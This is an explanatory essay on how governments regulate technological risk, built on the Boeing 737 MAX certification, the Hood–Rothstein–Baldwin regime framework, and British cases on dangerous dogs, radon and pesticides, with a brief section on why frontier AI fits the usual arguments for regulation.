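# Risk regulation regimes: how governments organise the regulation of technological risk, and what this suggests for a frontier AI regulator

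## What is risk regulation, and who carries it out?

Risk regulation is the control of activities that are useful but can injure people, damage property or harm the environment. Governments regulate the sale of medicines, the design of aircraft, the running of nuclear power stations, the conduct of banks and the safety of workplaces. They rarely do it alone. Companies test their own products, private associations write technical standards, insurers set conditions, and judges decide who pays after an accident. Scholars use the term "risk regulation regime" for the whole set of public and private institutions, rules and practices that control a particular risk.

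Koop and Lodge (2015), in *What is regulation?*, examined twenty highly cited articles from each of six social sciences and found that few authors define the term. Most nonetheless have the same typical case in mind: a public body deliberately sets binding standards for private businesses, monitors them and punishes breaches. Two definitions recur in the literature. The sociologist Philip Selznick described regulation as sustained and focused control by a public agency over activities that the community values. This separates regulation from most criminal law, because legislators want a regulated activity such as flying to continue, whereas they want robbery to stop. The legal scholar Julia Black defines regulation more widely, as a deliberate and continuing attempt to change how others behave, judged against defined standards, which may involve standard-setting, information-gathering and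 behaviour-modification. Her definition suits technological risk better because it doesn't require the regulator to be a government, and private bodies carry out much of the regulation in this area.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

Regulators distinguish between hazard and risk, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. The 2021 risk lexicon from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" and a risk as the combination of the hazard's level and the likelihood that it will cause harm. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of a company that stores a flammable liquid. The company can reduce the hazard by storing less of the liquid or switching to a safer one. It can also build a better store, which makes a fire less likely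 but leaves the hazard unchanged.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. If an accident would kill 10 people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. The toll is the same for an accident that would kill 1,000 people and has a one in 100,000 chance. Few people regard the two risks as equal. *Risk Regulation, Management and Compliance*, a report by Baldwin, Hutter and Rothstein for the public inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol, lists features that make a risk seem more or less serious, including its potential for catastrophe, its familiarity and whether people take it voluntarily. A regulator that only multiplies likelihood by severity will misjudge what the public expects of it.

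Multiplication also requires a probability, and sometimes nobody has one. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" only for cases in which calculation or past statistics show how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. A motor insurer with records of millions of journeys deals in risk, but the engineers who approved the first nuclear power stations had no comparable record. Knight did not think the line was sharp. Even uncertain cases show some regularity when grouped, and people facing a single decision still tend to estimate how likely their opinion is to be right and act on that estimate.

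Haines, drawing on the criminologist Pat O'Malley, argues in *Regulation and risk* that the language of risk lets authorities act on matters that may be unknowable, and that regulation then serves as visible proof that the risk is under control, even though the uncertainty remains. A probability in an official assessment may be a measured frequency or an expert's judgement, and the two deserve different degrees of trust. Where evidence is thin, HSE leans towards precaution and does not treat a lack of certainty as a reason to delay preventive action.

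### What an agency is

An agency is a public body that a legislature sets up, usually with some independence from ministers, to carry out particular laws. It employs specialists whom a parliament or ministry would not have. It has only the powers that a statute grants it, which commonly include making detailed rules, granting or refusing licences, entering premises, demanding documents and issuing orders. If the agency exceeds these powers, a company can ask a court to overturn its decision.

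Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a typical source of such powers. As the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) described the arrangement in 2001, a commission proposed new laws and standards, HSE enforced the law and licensed nuclear power stations, and local authorities covered most shops and offices. Ministers turned the commission's proposals into regulations. Parliament has since merged the commission into HSE and given nuclear licensing to a separate office. Judges ruled that "risk" in one section of the Act means the possibility of danger, not only actual danger, so the regulator can act before anyone is actually in danger.

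### An airliner from design to use

The Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet, is a good example of how these bodies work together, partly because the arrangements failed. The US Congress passed the statutes that require airliners to have official approval. It made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency within the Department of Transportation, responsible for approving them, and the FAA wrote the detailed rules. States agree on common minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations body. Private standards bodies add technical detail. One of them, RTCA, publishes guidance on aircraft software that the FAA accepts as a way to show compliance. A manufacturer may propose another way, but has to persuade the FAA that it is adequate.

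According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), aircraft approval has seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency and applies for approval of the design and the factory. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the aircraft must meet, and adds special conditions where a novel feature falls outside the existing rules. In the third phase, the manufacturer writes plans stating which tests, analyses or simulations will show compliance with each regulation, and the FAA judges whether those methods are sound. An audit of the factory follows. In the test phase, FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, and the agency authorises and oversees test flights. If all goes well, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design, and finally a production certificate, which allows mass production. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness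 certificate, but the holder of a production certificate can get one "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*.

The manufacturer does most of this testing, and some of the official checking too. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* explains that federal law lets the agency delegate work to qualified individuals and organisations, which then act on its behalf. At Boeing, Boeing employees do this work. Where other industries use an outside tester, such as an independent laboratory, aviation often uses an employee of the manufacturer who also acts for the regulator. The FAA insists that it "has never allowed companies to police themselves" and says that delegation multiplies the expertise available to it.

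Boeing applied for approval of the first MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, after the design had passed all the checks described above. The FAA treated the aircraft as an amended version of an older 737, and its experts took part in flight tests of the flight-control system, including software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Two MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that MCAS had reacted to false readings from a sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air.

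After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The FAA took over final approval of each new MAX from Boeing in 2019, and of each 787 Dreamliner in 2022, and returned that authority more than six years after the crashes, according to the news report *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and in response the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and supported a further rise to 47 the following May, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters.

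In 2020 Congress also passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which set stricter requirements for safety assessments and for studying how pilots respond to a system. The FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, on 20 October 2026. It was the first commercial aircraft approved under the full Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that testing involved nearly 1,000 flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. The smaller MAX 7, approved that August, had been under review for almost a decade, according to the FAA (2026). Airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash, to fit the older MAX aircraft with protection against false sensor readings.

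The courts took even longer. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the 2019 crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that the victim's widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility in open court for the first time. Insurers often bear part of such awards, which gives them a reason to demand precautions. Baldwin and colleagues cite fire insurers that insist on sprinklers. They add that this works only where insurers can tell good risks from bad, and that some sectors have too few recorded incidents for this.

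### Control before harm and control after it

Regulators can control risk before harm occurs by setting rules or requiring permission. They can approve a product, as with a type certificate, or license a firm or person to carry on an activity, and they can attach conditions. After harm occurs, a court can make the firm pay compensation (liability), a regulator can fine it, or the firm may have to recall and repair the product. The two kinds of control overlap in practice. The production limit on Boeing, for example, followed an accident and was meant to prevent another.

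Rules set in advance are costly to write and enforce, and a firm that meets the standard has no reason to do better. Liability costs the state little, but victims may not sue, or may be unable to prove who caused the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) gave four considerations for choosing between them: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. If the firm knows more, liability has the advantage, because the firm can choose its own precautions. Rules in advance are needed when the firm could not pay or would not be sued. Shavell concluded that governments should impose important direct constraints on activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

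Governments usually combine regulation with liability. Using a formal model, Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that regulation alone falls short because the regulator knows too little, that liability alone falls short because some firms escape payment, and that society generally does better with both. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, are less favourable to combining them. They argue that courts make mistakes, and that a firm that cannot predict court decisions may give up a useful activity. In some situations, they conclude, compliance with safety standards should protect a firm from lawsuits entirely. The disagreement is largely about how often courts err and how much society loses when firms give up useful activities. Under such protection, a firm with an approved but defective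 design, as in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, would owe its victims nothing.

### Why governments regulate technological risk

Economists usually justify regulation by market failure, where free bargaining between buyers and sellers leads to a poor result for society. In *Why Regulate?*, Baldwin, Cave and Lodge (2011) include the externality, a cost that falls on people outside the bargain, as one form of market failure. Flying, for example, can harm people who live under the flight path and who, unlike the passengers, did not choose the risk. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer has to take their losses into account unless the law intervenes.

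Another reason is that buyers often cannot judge safety. Passengers cannot inspect flight-control software, and expert customers may do little better. Airline pilots, for example, did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash. Requiring sellers to disclose dangers helps only if buyers can understand the disclosures and act on them.

The remaining reason is that some firms are too small to pay for a disaster they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. If a firm with assets *y* spends *x* on precautions, and the chance of an accident causing loss *L* is then *p(x)*, the best level of spending for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. The firm can lose no more than it owns, so if it is uninsured, indifferent to risk as such and liable for any accident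 it causes, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. If *L* is $2 billion, a $5 million device that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point saves society $20 million in expected losses. It saves the utility at most $1 million, which is less than its price, so the utility does not buy it.

Insurance is only a partial remedy. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims, so many such people will choose not to insure. When people do insure, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can check. An insurer can cheaply check for a safety device and lower the premium if there is one. But it may have no good way to check how well a utility trains its operators, and the cover then weakens the utility's motive to train them.

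These reasons have official standing in the United States, where guidelines under a 1993 executive order tell officials to ask whether a problem is a significant market failure before they recommend intervention. Zerbe and McCurdy argue that using market failure as a diagnostic test frequently produces bad advice. Market failure also doesn't fully explain what governments do. Haines points out that they regulate partly to reassure citizens and protect their own legitimacy, and these aims may not lead them to address the largest physical dangers.

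### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that develop them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One such model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other computer programs, so a single product can be used in industries that separate agencies oversee. The standard reasons for regulation plausibly apply. A criminal who attacks a hospital's computers with a model's help harms people who never used the model. Customers cannot inspect how a model works internally, and its developers only partly understand this. Even a very rich company is too small, in Shavell's sense, to pay for the harm from a large enough disaster. Much of the danger is uncertainty in Knight's sense, because new models have abilities that earlier ones lacked, and past accidents are a weak guide to them. Governments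 are designing regulation now because these abilities have grown and reached a very large public faster than legislatures have built institutions to oversee them. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several rival designs for a regulator.

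## What is a risk regulation regime, and how is one analysed?

The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX involved Congress, the FAA, private standards bodies and Boeing's own employees, so a study of any one of them would explain only part of what went wrong. *The Government of Risk* (Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, 2001) offers a way to study them together, as a risk regulation regime. Its definition of a regime includes institutions, rules, practices and "animating ideas". Animating ideas are the beliefs that guide the people who work in the regime, and they may differ from what the law requires.

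The book was an attempt to explain why British regulation looked so inconsistent. Its authors gave examples in their summary for *Risk&Regulation* (2001), the university magazine of the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation. The government held pesticides in drinking water to minute levels, but its recommended limits for radon, a natural radioactive gas, could allow 2,000 lung cancer deaths a year. It based road safety laws on long analyses of risk, but based a law on dangerous dogs on little more than newspaper headlines.

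### What the framework was written against

Much writing on risk in the 1990s described whole societies. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that people now live in a "risk society". In Baldwin and colleagues' summary of his view, dangers were once a matter of fate, but today's dangers come from human science, industry and decisions, and neither scientists nor ordinary politics can reassure the public about them. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone described Europe as a "regulatory state", one that governs more by making rules and supervising others than by owning industries or spending money.

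Other researchers studied single rules, such as the permitted level of one chemical. Such a study can show whether a limit is sensible, but may not show whether anyone measures the chemical or acts on the result. In *Where risk society meets the regulatory state*, Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) considered the society-wide accounts overgeneralised and looked for a level of analysis between those accounts and studies of single rules.

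A common claim is that regulators everywhere face growing demands for openness. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) checked this against six British regimes over about twenty years and found some evidence against it. Demands had grown in three regimes, those for benzene in the air, paedophiles released from prison, and pesticide residues. They had hardly grown for radon in homes, dangerous dogs or road accidents. Six cases are few, and Hood and Rothstein admit that scoring openness is imprecise. Still, if a change in society as a whole were driving the demands, they should have grown in more than half of the cases.

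### Detector, director and effector

The core of the framework comes from control theory, the engineering study of systems that hold something at a desired level. Central heating is a simple example. A thermometer measures a room's temperature, someone sets a dial to the temperature they want, and a boiler supplies heat when the reading is too low. In their 1999 paper, Hood and colleagues called the matching parts of a regime the detector (information-gathering), the director (standard-setting) and the effector (behaviour-modification).

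A heating system fails if it lacks a thermometer, a temperature setting or a boiler, and regulation fails in the same way if one of its components is missing. Inspectors who have a strict limit but no measurements do not know which factory to visit. If they have measurements but no limit, they cannot say which factory is at fault. If they have both but lack the power or willingness to act, they can only record the harm. Extra strength in one component therefore does little to make up for the absence of another.

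Unlike the parts of a heating system, which an engineer designs to work together, the parts of a regime are often run by separate bodies, each with its own budget, beliefs and critics. According to the authors' summary in the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation magazine, these parts sometimes work together, sometimes pull in opposite directions and are sometimes absent. Their gravest example is BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle that people can catch from infected meat. Britain had rules to keep the riskiest parts of the animal out of food, but officials failed to enforce them in abattoirs. Many regulators went on believing that BSE posed little danger to people long after the evidence suggested otherwise.

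### Context, content and the grid

The three components describe what a regime does. Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin used two further sets of headings to describe its surroundings and its make-up.

Regime context consists of the type of risk, the public's preferences and attitudes, and the organised interests involved, such as companies, trade unions, campaigners and professions. Regime content is the regulation itself, which is described by its size, structure and style. Size is the amount of regulation. Structure is how governments divide the work and resources among different bodies. Style is the working habits and attitudes of the people who regulate.

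Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* reproduces the grid that results from crossing these six headings with the three components. It has eighteen cells, and an analyst fills in each one for the regime in question by asking questions of this kind:

| | Information-gathering | Standard-setting | Behaviour-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context: type of risk** | Can people detect the danger themselves? | Do experts agree on what level is harmful? | Can people avoid the danger or sue over it? |
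| **Context: public attitudes** | Do people want the facts published? | How much risk will people accept? | Will people put up with enforcement? |
| **Context: organised interests** | Who holds the data, and do they want it kept secret? | Who lobbies over the limit? | Who pays to comply, and can they delay it? |
| **Content: size** | How much testing takes place? | How strict are the rules? | How much effort goes into enforcement? |
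| **Content: structure** | Which bodies collect information? | Which bodies set standards? | Which bodies enforce them? |
| **Content: style** | Do officials search for problems or wait for complaints? | Do officials rely on formal analysis or on judgement? | Do enforcers persuade or prosecute? |

The columns matter because the answers may differ between them. Public alarm may lead ministers to set a strict limit, for instance, while an industry persuades them to postpone enforcing it. An analyst who describes the whole regime as "strict" or "lax" would miss this difference.

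The grid was applied to nine regimes, all in the United Kingdom: attacks by dangerous dogs outside the home, radon in homes, radon in workplaces, benzene from vehicle exhausts and other outdoor sources, benzene in workplaces, reoffending by convicted paedophiles, injuries from motor vehicles on local roads, pesticide residues in food, and pesticide residues in drinking water. Six of these form three pairs, each with the same hazard in two settings. If officials treat radon differently at home and at work, the physical properties of the gas cannot fully explain the difference.

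### Dangerous dogs

Parliament rushed the Dangerous Dogs Act through in 1991 after a series of attacks. The context explains some of the hurry. Dog attacks are sudden and visible, victims often have no control over the animal, and newspapers reported the attacks prominently. Ministers had a duty to consult British dog experts, but no industry stood to lose enough to slow the bill down.

The standard was severe. The Act banned four types of dog bred for fighting or similar work, of which the pit bull terrier was the most common in Britain. Spark's *Striking the balance* (2013), a legal article on dog welfare, explains that an owner could keep such a dog only by adding it to an official list of exempted animals and having it neutered. The courts originally had to order the destruction of any banned dog that was not on the list, even a family pet that had never hurt anyone. The Act also made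 it an offence to let a dog of any type be dangerously out of control in a public place, which required only that someone had reasonable grounds to fear that the dog would bite.

Information-gathering was much weaker. Hood and Rothstein found that, outside Northern Ireland, owners had no duty to register a dog unless it belonged to one of the four types. Nobody had to report attacks, and no authority had to compile statistics on them. The Act partly made up for this by having courts presume that a dog belonged to a banned type unless its owner proved otherwise. This made it easier to convict owners whom the police had already found, but did not help the police find others.

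Behaviour-modification was strong in law but soon weakened in practice. According to a summary written for the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation, police constables enforced the Act for a short time, then went back to the traditional view that every dog is allowed one free bite, because they wanted to keep public support and avoid being bitten. Parliament softened the penalties in 1997 by allowing courts to spare a dog that posed no danger to the public. A court can now also order that a dog be destroyed only if its owner fails to keep it under control. These changes left the list of banned types as it was, so the standard remained severe despite the milder enforcement.

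Most commentators regard the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 as a failure. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) reports that even the High Court considered it unworkable in practice. In *Assessing the Dangerous Dogs Act*, Baldwin, Hood and Rothstein (2000) tested the common opinion that the Act was "a cardinal example of poor, ill-thought-out regulation". They applied the evaluation methods of the Better Regulation Task Force, which advised the British government on the quality of its rules. Spark reports that they suggested the Act, judged as a regulatory law, was not the universal failure that people often describe.

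A regulatory law can fail in several ways, and failing in one does not mean it has failed in the others. It may aim at the wrong target. Spark argues that careless or cruel owners are the real danger and that the type of dog matters much less. A law may also go unenforced, or achieve its aim but impose too great a burden. The aim itself is also open to dispute. A law meant to remove four types of dog from Britain could succeed even if the total number of bites went up, because other dogs bite too. The regime was poorly set up to measure whether the Act made people safer, which is the question that matters most to the public. Critics who point to continuing attacks need to know how many there would have been without the Act, and no authority had a duty to collect the figures needed to estimate this.

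British ministers have since used the same remedy again. Weir, in *Dangerous Dogs*, reports that after further attacks the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a ban in September 2023 on the XL Bully, a large American type, which took effect on 31 December. Weir calls both measures reactive. In the terms of the grid, ministers again responded to a failure by changing the standard, the component they can change most quickly and visibly.

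### Radon in homes

Radon in homes is almost the opposite case. The gas forms when uranium decays in rocks and soil, and it seeps through gaps in floors and collects indoors. It has no colour, taste or smell, and the cancer it causes appears years later. A briefing for the UK Parliament (2001) gave an official estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year, more than any other cause of lung cancer except smoking. Householders were still fairly relaxed about it. Some accepted radiation that was "natural" while worrying about radiation from nuclear power stations. No company produces the radon in a house, so campaigners had no obvious culprit to attack, and a small group of radiation experts kept control of policy.

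These experts were good at gathering information, and the state knew far more about radon in homes than about dog bites. The government began offering free tests in 1987, and by 2001 it had measured radon in 400,000 homes, at a cost of £10 million to £12 million. The National Radiological Protection Board, its advisory body on radiation, used the results to map the risk across the country. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, officials had by 1998 offered a test to every home in England with more than a 5% chance of a high reading. But owners could refuse a test, and the government published results by area, not by house.

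In 1990 the Board recommended a precise but voluntary standard for existing homes, an "Action Level" of 200 becquerels per cubic metre of air, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The average British home has about 20. The Board estimated that living at the Action Level carried a lifetime lung cancer risk of about 1 in 30. Only builders of new homes faced a binding rule, which applied to parts of Devon and Cornwall from 1988 and to other affected areas of England and Wales from 1999.

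Behaviour-modification consisted mainly of advice, and few people took it. Most remedies cost £1,000 or less, and a common one is to dig a small pit under the floor and use a fan to draw the gas outside. Yet only around 10% of households that knew they were above the Action Level had taken effective action, according to the UK Parliament briefing. Some did not get round to acting, some thought a reading just above the limit was not worth the trouble, and others lacked advice they trusted.

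Simple arithmetic shows how the weak component held back the strong one. Officials estimated that 100,000 homes were above the Action Level and had found about 40,000 of them. If 10% of those households acted, the regime had dealt with about 4,000 homes:

*share of dangerous homes repaired = share found × share of those repaired = 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04*

Finding all the remaining affected homes would have raised the share repaired from 4% to 10%, if householders went on behaving as before. Persuading every householder who already had a high reading to make repairs would have raised it to 40%. The government had spent roughly £2,500 to £3,000 on testing for each home repaired, more than twice the price of a typical repair. The tests also helped map where new houses needed protection, but more testing alone was a poor way to make existing homes safer.

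Ministers did address the weak component. In a pilot scheme, three local councils became the public face of the campaign, while central government provided technical advice and free tests in the background. The rate at which householders sought advice and made repairs doubled, though the effect of the councils can't be separated from that of the free retests offered with them. The government then extended the scheme to the worst-affected areas of England, with a budget of £1 million a year for three years.

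The imbalance between the components has lasted. The draft second edition of the UK government's *UK National Radon Action Plan* reports that the national database now holds results from about 600,000 homes. The *Ionising Radiation (Basic Safety Standards) (Miscellaneous Provisions) Regulations 2018* require ministers to set a reference level, publish information and keep an action plan. But for people who own the home they live in, the Action Level is still a recommendation, according to UKHSA's *What is the Action Level*. Tenants have more protection, because councils can take enforcement action over radon in rented homes.

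### What a study of one agency would miss

The workplace regime for radon shows why the choice of unit of analysis matters. Employers, unlike householders, have faced legal controls on radon since 1985. HSE enforces them in industrial premises and local councils do so elsewhere. Rothstein (2002), in *Neglected Risk Regulation*, found that fewer than 10,000 of 110,000 workplaces had been tested. Someone who studied only HSE's legal powers and its policy of inspecting the riskiest premises first would have expected good control. The state seldom measured radon in workplaces, despite the binding limit there, but measured it thoroughly in homes, where it required little.

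Rothstein interviewed officials to find out why. HSE's radiation specialists took radon seriously, but they spent their time on hospitals, nuclear sites and other places that use artificial sources of radiation. The general inspectors who visited ordinary workplaces knew little about radiation and could not see or smell the gas. They also felt that an employer was hardly to blame for something that came out of the ground, and they had no career incentive to look harder. "There is not a lot of kudos in pushing radon," a senior HSE official told him. Rothstein calls this "institutional attenuation", meaning that the way an organisation works makes its inspectors less aware of a risk, or less convinced that the rules on it matter.

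When one council in the English Midlands asked 500 businesses to test for radon, it had to serve enforcement notices on only 18, so employers were not the obstacle. Behaviour-modification worked once somebody started to gather information. HSE's formal powers were adequate all along, so examining them alone would not have revealed the problem.

In other cases the failure involves several bodies, so no single agency's records show it. In 1980 the European Community set a limit for pesticides in drinking water of 0.1 parts per billion, which in practice meant almost none. British officials at first assumed that their water met the limit, but research soon showed that much of it, particularly in England, did not. Ministers then told suppliers they could ignore the European limit as long as they met looser British limits based on health. A study of only the European lawmakers would have found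 one of the strictest standards in the world, but missed that much of Britain's tap water exceeded it.

Hood and Rothstein trace the change to 1989, when the government sold the water companies in England and Wales. Ministers were no longer responsible for supplying the water, so they had less to fear from bad results. A new regulatory system made monitoring compulsory and the results public. The companies spent about £2 billion to meet the limit and recovered the money from their customers. In food, by contrast, government bodies became more open about pesticide residues, but the regime as a whole stayed fairly closed because supermarkets could still treat their own test results as commercial secrets.

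### Criticisms and replies

The geographer John Adams, in *Demoting the ruler of shaky kingdom* (2002), a review for *Times Higher Education*, objected that the book's central concept was elusive. He quoted the authors' admission that "No one has ever seen a risk-regulation regime" and that there is no single correct way of conceiving one. He complained that by the end of the book a regime had come to have an unlimited number of dimensions, and that readers had little guidance on which to keep.

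The authors had already conceded much of this, writing that the analysis of regimes was in its infancy and that they wanted more debate about alternatives. Analysts have to decide where a regime's boundary lies, and the choice affects their findings. If radon is treated as one regime, Britain had both a large measurement programme and a binding limit. Separating homes from workplaces shows that the measurement was in homes and the limit was in workplaces. This is a reason to state the boundary and try a different one before drawing conclusions. It is a weaker reason to give up the concept, since people who study markets or ecosystems have to draw boundaries too.

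Adams also thought that the radon puzzle depended on an assumption. The book accepted an expert estimate of about 2,500 deaths a year and asked why the state did so little, when the answer might have been that radon was not a significant risk. Later evidence suggests that the risk is significant. The UK government plan cites large pooled studies in which each extra 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre raised a person's risk of lung cancer by 16%, including at levels below the Action Level. But the plan puts the toll at somewhat more than 1,100 deaths a year, less than half the book's figure. Adams's objection also applies to other regimes, because an analyst who calls a regime too weak or too strong is relying on an estimate of the risk that may be disputed.

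Adams recommended cultural theory as an alternative. It traces attitudes to risk to a small number of shared outlooks, which would limit the possible types of regime to a manageable number. However, the nine regimes differed greatly even though they all belonged to one country, with the same mixture of outlooks among its people. A cultural theorist would have to explain why one outlook prevailed in regulating dogs and another in regulating radon, and the explanation would probably involve the interest groups and institutions that the grid already includes.

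A framework with eighteen cells might also seem able to fit any result after the event, so Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) derived a prediction and tested it in *Explaining risk regulation regimes*. If governments stepped in only as far as needed to correct failures of markets and the courts, the pattern of regulation should follow from the type of risk. Of the four regimes they compared with this prediction, only the one for dangerous dogs fitted, and not completely.

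The British focus was a limitation, because studying nine regimes under one government cannot show which features come from the risk and which from the country. Hood and the political scientist Martin Lodge partly addressed this in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (2002), which compared dangerous dog laws across Western Europe and looked closely at Germany and the UK. They found that even a single dog bite could force politicians to act in certain political conditions, but that each country's institutions still shaped how they responded.

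The remaining complaint is that the framework describes regimes but gives little advice on how to design them. Regulatory Frontlines notes that the book contains no blueprint for an ideal regime and was never meant to. The book's stated aim was primarily diagnostic. Its modest recommendations were that reformers look at the whole system before changing a part of it, accept that some risks are harder to control than others, and concentrate on managing the danger instead of shielding politicians and officials from blame.

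A diagnosis of this kind still has practical value. A minister in 2001 could have learned from it that persuading householders to act on high radon readings was more promising than further testing. The minister would have had to decide separately whether to make repairs compulsory, because that depends on how far the state should protect people from a danger in their own homes.

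## Why are some risks regulated heavily and others lightly?

Dangerous dogs and radon in homes show that the size of a danger does not determine how strictly a government regulates it. In *The Government of Risk*, Hood and colleagues tested three other explanations on nine British regimes. Governments may regulate where markets fail, where the public demands it, or where organised groups want it. An explanation may fit one component of a regime but not another.

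### Market failure

Moss and Balleisen note that social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s often thought market failure was enough to justify government intervention. Hood and colleagues turned this view into a prediction about what governments actually do, the "minimal feasible response" hypothesis. It holds that the state will step in only where people find it very hard or expensive to learn about a danger, or to avoid it through their own purchases or a lawsuit. Shoppers can smell sour milk and go to another shop next time, so the state would do little about it. Pedestrians can't measure the benzene in street air or avoid breathing it, so the state would measure and limit it.

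Apart from the one for dangerous dogs, the regimes that Hood and colleagues tested didn't fit this prediction. Some were lighter than predicted and others stricter. Outdoor benzene seems to have been regulated too lightly. Scientists had known for almost thirty years that it can cause cancer by damaging genes, according to Hood and Rothstein, but until the 1990s the British government collected little or no information on it and set no legal limit. The limit on pesticides in drinking water was stricter than the theory would suggest. The government had scientific advice that most breaches posed no danger to health.

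In principle, market failure should explain information-gathering best, because one of its two tests is the cost of finding out about a danger, but information-gathering on benzene is a counterexample. According to the book's summary in the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation's *Risk&Regulation* (2001), the theory explains some of the variety among regimes, but not the cases in which the state did more than expected or took little interest. The theory was mainly useful as a baseline. Once analysts know what a government concerned only with market failure would have done, they can look for what made the real government act differently.

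### Public opinion

If governments respond to the public, regulation should be strict where people are worried and lax where they are not. This fits the regulation of dangerous dogs and of radon in homes fairly well. The Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation summary reports that public opinion helped explain some features of regimes, particularly standards that governments set while the public was alarmed.

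Public opinion explained less about what happened after rules were set. The pesticide limit for drinking water matched what the public wanted, but the government delayed enforcing it to avoid the cost. It could probably do so because few voters follow enforcement.

It is also unclear what counts as public opinion. Hood and his co-authors observed that governments pay more attention to front-page headlines than to detailed studies of public attitudes, so a minister who appears to be responding to the public may be responding to editors. Lodge (2011), in *Risk, Regulation and Crisis*, notes that their book found little evidence of a link between a risk's prominence in the media and the type of regime. Lodge adds that the book considered only how much attention a risk received. Newspapers might be calling for a ban or complaining about meddling officials, which would push ministers in opposite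 directions.

### Organised interests

Small, well-organised groups may have more influence than the general public, because each member has a lot at stake and can follow the details. If so, we would expect a regime to suit the groups best placed to lobby for or against it. Hood and colleagues counted campaigners and the professions that work inside the state among these groups, as well as companies, so their explanation is wider than regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator.

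European rules on air quality followed the wishes of environmental groups and the public, but the transport lobby won a delay of several years before the rules took effect. Police and probation officers pressed successfully for the register of sex offenders that Parliament created in 1997. In 2000, they and human rights groups kept it confidential despite campaigns by newspapers and local residents. These examples suggest that organised interests explain better than public opinion how a regime modifies behaviour and who sees the information it collects.

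A risk may be neglected because no group takes it up. Rothstein reported that radon at work may cause as many as 250 deaths a year, similar to the annual number of workplace fatalities. A test cost an employer only about £160 on average, and repairs about £1,500. But radon isn't tied to any particular industry, so neither trade unions nor businesses paid it much attention, and almost nobody pressed inspectors to look for it. One official added that in the early 1990s the government had discouraged strict enforcement as part of its deregulation programme.

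It isn't always clear which explanation applies. In *Regulating Risk*, a study of pesticides, medicines and chemicals, Perlman argues that companies with a more profitable alternative to sell use safety information that only they hold to win stricter standards for their less profitable products. Such a standard may remove a real danger and please a worried public as well as help the company, so an observer who saw only the standard would probably attribute it to public opinion.

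According to the publisher's description of Hood and colleagues' book, different factors may shape different parts of the same regime. This is realistic, but it makes the account hard to refute. The market failure explanation is the most useful in this respect, because it made a definite prediction that turned out to be mostly wrong.

### Blame avoidance

Officials also want to avoid blame when something goes wrong. To study this, Hood and Rothstein looked at how organisations respond to demands for openness, meaning clearer procedures, wider participation and a greater duty to explain decisions. An organisation that publishes more about its work gives its critics more to use against it, so its response to these demands should show how much it fears blame. Of their six regimes, they concentrated on the three where such demands had grown, which covered released sex offenders, benzene and pesticide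 residues.

Hood and Rothstein compared three hypotheses about how organisations respond to outside demands. The simplest was that organisations do exactly what people ask of them. The opposite hypothesis came from the theory of autopoiesis, which treats an organisation as a closed system that outsiders cannot directly control. Such an organisation would turn any demand to its own purposes and change as little as possible. The third hypothesis, a middle position adapted from the work of the accounting scholar Richard Laughlin, was that organisations retreat in stages. An organisation first rejects the demand, then rearranges its procedures but keeps its values. If the pressure continues, it adopts new values, at first in one part and eventually throughout.

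Before 1997 the British state had no duty to collect information on where child sex offenders lived after prison. The Sex Offenders Act then required the police to record their names and addresses. Some American states published such details, but British officials worked hard to keep them from the public. They had good reason to, because publication might provoke vigilante attacks and drive offenders into hiding, where nobody could supervise them. The register also exposed officials to more blame. If a registered offender attacked a child, people would ask what the police had done with the information.

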